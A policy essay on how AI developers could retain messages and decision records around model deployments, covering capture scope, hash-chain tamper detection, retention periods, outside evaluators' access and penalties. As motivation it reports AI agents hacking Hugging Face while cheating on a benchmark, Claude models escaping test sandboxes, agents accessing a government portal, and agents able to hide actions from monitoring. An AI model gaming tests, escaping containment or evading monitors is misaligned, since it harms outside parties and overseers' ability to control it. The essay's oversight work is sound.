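A retention rule that covers only major public releases would have missed some of the most serious incidents of 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' systems. Neither incident began with a release to customers. Companies would probably still prefer the narrower rule, because major releases are few, each has a date, and companies already write reports for them.

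A deployment decision includes a decision to use a model inside the company, but it is unclear whether running a test counts as use, so a drafter should settle this explicitly. It would make sense to include any test in which a highly capable model can act through software tools while some of its usual safeguards are off. One file could cover a month of similar tests, since evaluators would otherwise spend too much time on paperwork. The rule could require a full file for a filter change only if the change weakens a protection that the last file relied on.

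The record should also include decisions to delay a deployment. In evidence from the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee used its power. With records of these decisions, a later board could compare the risks that justified a delay with the risks an earlier board accepted.

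The next choice is whose messages to keep. Supporters of full capture would include everyone. If a developer has 2,000 employees who each send 50 messages on 250 working days a year, this would add 25 million messages to its archive each year. Capturing only 20 people's messages would add 250,000, or 1 per cent as many. People who worry about privacy and candour would much prefer the smaller archive, but its value depends on which 20 people are chosen.

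If the rule covered only the people who sign the approval, it could miss the evaluator who found the problem. The rule should also cover anyone else whose agreement the company needs, the lead evaluators, the person responsible for the safeguards and whoever sets the launch date. It should cover executives' assistants too, because an executive could otherwise send sensitive messages through them. Capturing an account also preserves what other people write to it, so 20 accounts would contain messages from far more than 20 employees.

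A rule could require these people to keep only messages about the decision, as the investment adviser rule does for its listed subjects. That would be cheaper, but it would again let the writers choose which messages to keep. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised through normal business channels, including discussions about launches, so an important objection may appear among routine messages.

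A reasonable compromise is to capture everything on the named people's work accounts and have someone else, such as a records officer who reports to the board, remove the personal messages a few months later. Switching capture on for each decision would be less practical. If a company makes 50 decisions a year and each takes 30 of its 250 working days, an average of six will be open at any time, so senior executives would need to be covered all year, though an engineer who worked on one release might be covered for only a few weeks.

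### Apps, meetings and AI agents

OpenAI's policy lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct under business records, next to failing to keep records that are under a legal hold. A ban like this is easy to write, but JPMorgan had one too, and its employees still used unapproved channels. The alternative is to give the named people an approved app that saves their messages to the archive and is good enough that they want to use it.

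People will still receive some messages on the wrong app, and they should be able to fix this by copying the conversation into the archive within one working day. The deadline has to be shorter than the deletion timers people use. The 20-day deadline in the federal rule that applied to the Signal group about Yemen was too long for this reason. A company could then be lenient towards someone who answers a customer on WhatsApp and files a copy that afternoon, and much stricter with someone who sets a deletion timer and files nothing.

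Speech is hard to handle under any of the four views. A supporter of full capture might record every meeting about a release, but that would be the most intrusive option and would probably lead people to have difficult conversations outside the meetings. A short note would be less burdensome. If named people change a decision, its conditions or its timing in conversation, one of them could write down by the next working day what changed, who was present and who objected, without having to attribute every remark.

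The company should keep any automatic transcript as it would keep a message. Staff could turn off transcription to avoid this, but they would still have to write the note.

A retention rule would also have to cover AI agents that summarise test results, draft the memo or post in the chat where staff discuss a release. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt's account of helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, in which he found that AI agents' analyses of the material were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Executives who read only an agent's summary could repeat its mistakes in good faith.

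Suppose an agent had summarised the tests in the invented case and left out the three failures. An investigator would need both the summary and the original results to tell whether the executives had ignored the failures or never seen them. The archive should keep what the agent wrote, the instructions it received, the model version and a list of the files it used. The company's ordinary logging rules can still cover agents that play no part in deployment decisions.

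### Making changes to the archive visible

The SEC's rule for broker-dealers, which requires either unerasable storage or a full audit trail, is a good model for protecting the archive. AI developers have the added problem that their own models may be able to access the archive. In an October 2026 post listed in its *Updates*, the nonprofit METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure as those systems start to cover up misbehaviour.

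An archive of human messages should be out of reach of the company's agents, and of any administrator who answers to the people whose messages it holds. The Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

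One standard way to reveal tampering is a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. For each new message *m*ₙ, the archive calculates:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*m*ₙ))

Each value depends on the one before it, and therefore on every earlier message. Suppose the company sends the latest value to an outside auditor each evening. If somebody rewrites Tuesday's message on Friday, the recalculated values from Tuesday onwards will no longer match the ones the auditor received, so the auditor can detect the change without reading any messages.

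The method also works with a retention period. When a message expires, the company can delete *m*ₙ and keep its fingerprint, so the auditor can still check the chain. The archive should add random characters to each message before hashing it and delete them with the message. Otherwise, someone could guess that a deleted message was "yes" and confirm the guess from the fingerprint. But a hash chain can't detect a message that never entered the archive, so the company would still need to check what people do on their phones.

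### How long to keep the messages

A message has to last until somebody knows to ask for it. Let *R* be the retention period, and divide the wait into four parts:

- *L* is the time from the message to the decision;
- *I* is the time from the decision to the incident;
- *D* is the time from the incident to its discovery;
- *Q* is the time an inquiry then needs to secure the messages.

The message survives only if *R* > *L* + *I* + *D* + *Q*.

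In the invented case, the evaluator reported the failures one day before the executives agreed to go ahead. The incident happened 119 days after they agreed, and an investigator asked for the records 60 days later. If the company discovered the incident immediately, the retention period had to exceed 1 + 119 + 0 + 60 = 180 days. The chat tool kept messages for 90 days, half that long.

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long delays are in practice. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR published its findings on 26 August. On 29 October, House Democrats were still writing to OpenAI about warnings that employees had reportedly given before the breach.

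Anthropic's test incidents took longer to come out. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July, and the Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the evaluations involved went back to April. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website. An agent is said to have entered a Medicare portal on 18 June, with notice to the government on 10 September and a hearing on 6 October, but these dates need firmer confirmation than the others.

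| Incident | Later event | Days since the incident began |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (11 July) | OpenAI links it to its agents (20 July) | 9 |
| Hugging Face attack (11 July) | METR publishes its findings (26 August) | 46 |
| Hugging Face attack (11 July) | House Democrats' letter (29 October) | 110 |
| Anthropic test incidents (from April) | Anthropic discloses them (30 July) | 91 to 120 for an incident in April |
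| Australian portal (18 June, unconfirmed) | Government learns of it (10 September) | 84 |
| Australian portal (18 June, unconfirmed) | Hearing (6 October) | 110 |

A 90-day setting would have deleted messages from the day of any April incident before Anthropic told the public. Anthropic knew sooner and may have saved its messages in time, so this calculation applies to outsiders who could act only after the disclosure. In the Australian case, officials would have had six days after the notice to save messages from the day of the access.

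All these figures count from the incident, although an investigator would mostly want messages from before it. The *New York Times* reported that employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face breach. A warning given on 1 May, for example, would have been 181 days old when the lawmakers wrote. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which will have the longest delays.

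A more cautious calculation might allow 60 days for discussion before a release, a year until the incident, 120 days until its discovery and 180 days for the inquiry. The total is 725 days, or almost two years. Three years would leave a fair margin, and broker-dealers already keep their messages that long.

The company should keep the decision file for longer. The retention period should start when the company withdraws the model, because a model may cause harm in its final week of use. Five years from that date seems reasonable for a document with so little personal information. If a model stayed in use for more than three years, an investigator might have to rely on the file alone.

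An automatic stop on deletion would reduce *Q* to almost nothing. A defined event would trigger it, whereas a litigation hold depends on the company's lawyers deciding that a lawsuit is foreseeable. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office already lists suitable events in its definition of a critical safety incident: theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

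The stop on deletion would have to be narrow. According to ITPro, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If 80 incidents were spread evenly over a year, there would be a new one every four or five days, and a company-wide stop would never end. The stop should apply only to the people and the model involved, and last until an auditor or regulator confirms that it has copies. A board member or embedded evaluator should also be able to start one, in case managers don't want to call something an incident.

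### What embedded evaluators can see so far

Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates to read an archive before anything goes wrong. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these evaluators could follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys its models, but that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators should have or how they should report it.

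Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for METR, the broadest access that either Anthropic or OpenAI has offered an outsider. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

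Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights.

Redactions can be extensive even when a reviewer has as much access as METR had. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

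Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which is much better than an unmarked omission. But they can't check the conclusions unless somebody keeps the evidence. The five-year rules in New York and California cover documents that developers must publish by law, and a voluntary METR report isn't obviously one of them. A retention rule should require the developer to keep the full version of any outside assessment and the evidence behind it.

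OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, on stricter terms. Each group sent one researcher. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. A later investigator should start with the full report, if OpenAI has kept it.

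Under the November agreements, OpenAI will in many cases approve each member of the outside team and choose which employees the team can speak to, according to Mother Jones. Apollo Research has somewhat better terms on redactions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, thezvi reports.

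According to thezvi, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce, another assessor, plan for early 2027 would come closest. It would include information on how test results inform decisions to release models.

Negotiations over these terms have been difficult. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

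An evaluator with employee-like access can't read a chat that expired last month, because employees can't read it either. Access therefore has to be paired with retention, which these negotiations don't address.

More access helps evaluators only if they have time to use it. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. A small archive of messages from the right people may be more useful to such a team than a complete one.

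### Privilege, trade secrets and protected disclosures

Companies would probably let a regulator read the archive only after a formal legal demand, while evaluators would want direct access. A sensible compromise would let auditors and embedded evaluators read every decision file, and open the messages behind a particular decision if they give a written reason. Regulators could do the same under their own powers. To protect candour, managers shouldn't be able to search the archive without permission from someone outside their chain of command. The archive should log every search.

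Legal privilege is an easy way around a retention rule if privileged messages never enter the archive. Some Google employees added a lawyer to their emails because they thought this would keep the emails secret. Genuine legal advice can also be central to a safety decision. In the story about GPT-4 Turbo, the crucial fact was what OpenAI's top lawyer had or hadn't said about a safety review, and a company might well claim privilege over a message about that.

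The company should archive privileged messages but keep them sealed. It could give the evaluator a list with the date, sender, recipients and general subject of each sealed message, and an independent lawyer could resolve disputes. The list wouldn't reveal the advice, but the evaluator would notice if the company had labeled half the discussion of a failed test as legal advice.

Trade secrets need similar treatment. A developer has good reason to stop evaluators from publishing its best model's design, and perhaps to stop most of them from reading about it. But the safety concern may be about the design itself, as it was for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. An evaluator who can't see anything about model architecture can't read an argument over whether a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning. A government specialist, or one evaluator who agrees not to work for a competitor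 for a time, could be allowed to read such messages but not publish them.

Protected disclosures should stay out of the archive, because automatically capturing messages could undermine two promises in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*. The policy says staff are always free to report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first, and that OpenAI can't use metadata to identify anyone who reports anonymously through its Integrity Line.

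The rule should exempt whole channels rather than ask employees to label protected messages, because the labels would identify those messages. The company would not capture messages to the reporting line, and staff could contact authorities or their own lawyers from personal phones. The rule should also bar the company from searching the archive for the source of a protected disclosure, though the company could still investigate a suspected leak of trade secrets. OpenAI makes the same distinction, prohibiting the disclosure of trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

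### Penalties and checks

A fixed penalty is predictable, but it is hard to find one figure that suits every developer. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would barely affect the largest companies. A penalty set as a share of revenue adjusts automatically to a company's size. At one per cent, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would pay $5 million, and one with $50 billion would pay $500 million. Large developers would prefer the fixed sum, while a smaller competitor might prefer the percentage.

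The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court counted a missing archive as a violation on each of 90 days, the maximum would be $90 million. As in New York, the penalty could apply to a large developer that had promised in its published framework to keep the records.

As in the SEC's cases, the penalty should be lower for companies that report themselves. How much lower depends on the chance of getting caught. Let *P* be the full penalty, *q* the chance that the regulator finds the violation anyway, and *d* the discount. A company that considers only the expected cost will report itself if:

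(1 − *d*)*P* < *qP*, which means *d* > 1 − *q*

If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the discount must exceed 90 per cent. Few legislators would accept that, so the regulator needs a better chance of finding violations.

Checking a random sample of people can help. Suppose four of the 20 named people discuss releases on an unrecorded app, and an outside examiner checks five of the 20 at random. The chance of missing all four is (16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) × (13/17) × (12/16), or about 28 per cent. That leaves a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one, so a discount of just over 28 per cent would be enough. Checking ten people would raise the chance of finding at least one to about 96 per cent. These figures assume that the examiner can recognise a violation, which is difficult if someone has already deleted the app.

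A random draw would also make it harder for managers to single out an employee they dislike. The examiner could start by checking the archive for suspicious gaps, such as a launch week in which an executive sent no messages. The examiner should inspect personal phones only after that, and only for conversations with people involved in the decision.

Personal attestation would add some pressure. Each named person could sign a statement that they had archived all their written messages about the decision or had listed the ones they hadn't. The executives in the invented case would have to file their Signal exchange, admit that it had existed or sign a false statement. Signing a false statement is a much more deliberate act than letting a timer run. But signatures lose their effect if people give them constantly. If 20 people signed for each of 50 decisions a year, they would produce 1,000 statements.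 It would be better for the final approver to sign each time and the other 19 to sign quarterly, for a total of 126.

### The invented case under four rules

The comparison below uses the hypothetical developer with 2,000 employees and 50 deployment decisions a year. It keeps captured messages for three years, and its decision memo has required fields for test results, objections and conditions. The evaluator is one of the 20 named people. An investigator asks for the records on day 180.

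| Rule | What survives | Yearly cost | Main loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation hold only | The original memo calling the safeguards adequate | Very little until a dispute begins | Timers that run out before anyone expects a lawsuit; speech |
| Full capture | The evaluator's report and the original memo; the Signal exchange if the executives' phones feed the archive | Storing and protecting 25 million messages; the greatest loss of privacy | Phones outside the archive; speech |
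| Decision memo only | A fuller memo with the three failures, the evaluator's objection and the plan to retest, if people complete it honestly | About 3,000 hours of staff time | False or incomplete reasons, with no messages to check them against; speech |
| Memo plus capture for named decision-makers | The fuller memo and the evaluator's report; the executives' exchange if they use the approved app or file a copy | About 3,000 hours of staff time, and 250,000 messages | People missing from the list; phones outside the archive; speech |

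The litigation hold does worst because the incident that triggers it comes too late to save the messages. Full capture and the combined rule save the same messages here, but the combined rule also produces a better memo and stores 1 per cent as many messages. The memo alone is a good option for a company whose executives are honest, but the investigator has to trust them.

If the executives agree to the release in a corridor instead of on Signal, no rule preserves their exact words. Under full capture, the investigator can see that the memo omitted the evaluator's warning but may learn nothing about why. Under the memo-only rule, the executives have to give a reason, which may be false. The combined rule also requires a note of the conversation, and the investigator can compare the executives' account with the evaluator's original report. Two determined executives could still hide that they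 made the decision for commercial reasons, but both would have to leave those reasons out of the note, sign a misleading file and stick to the same story in separate interviews.

Full capture works better when someone with an important message isn't on the list. A junior engineer might have found a fourth failure and told only a friend on another team, or a salesperson might have promised the model to a customer by a certain date. The company could catch some of these messages by letting any employee add one to the decision file before the release, but only if the engineer realised the message mattered and the salesperson wanted to disclose theirs.
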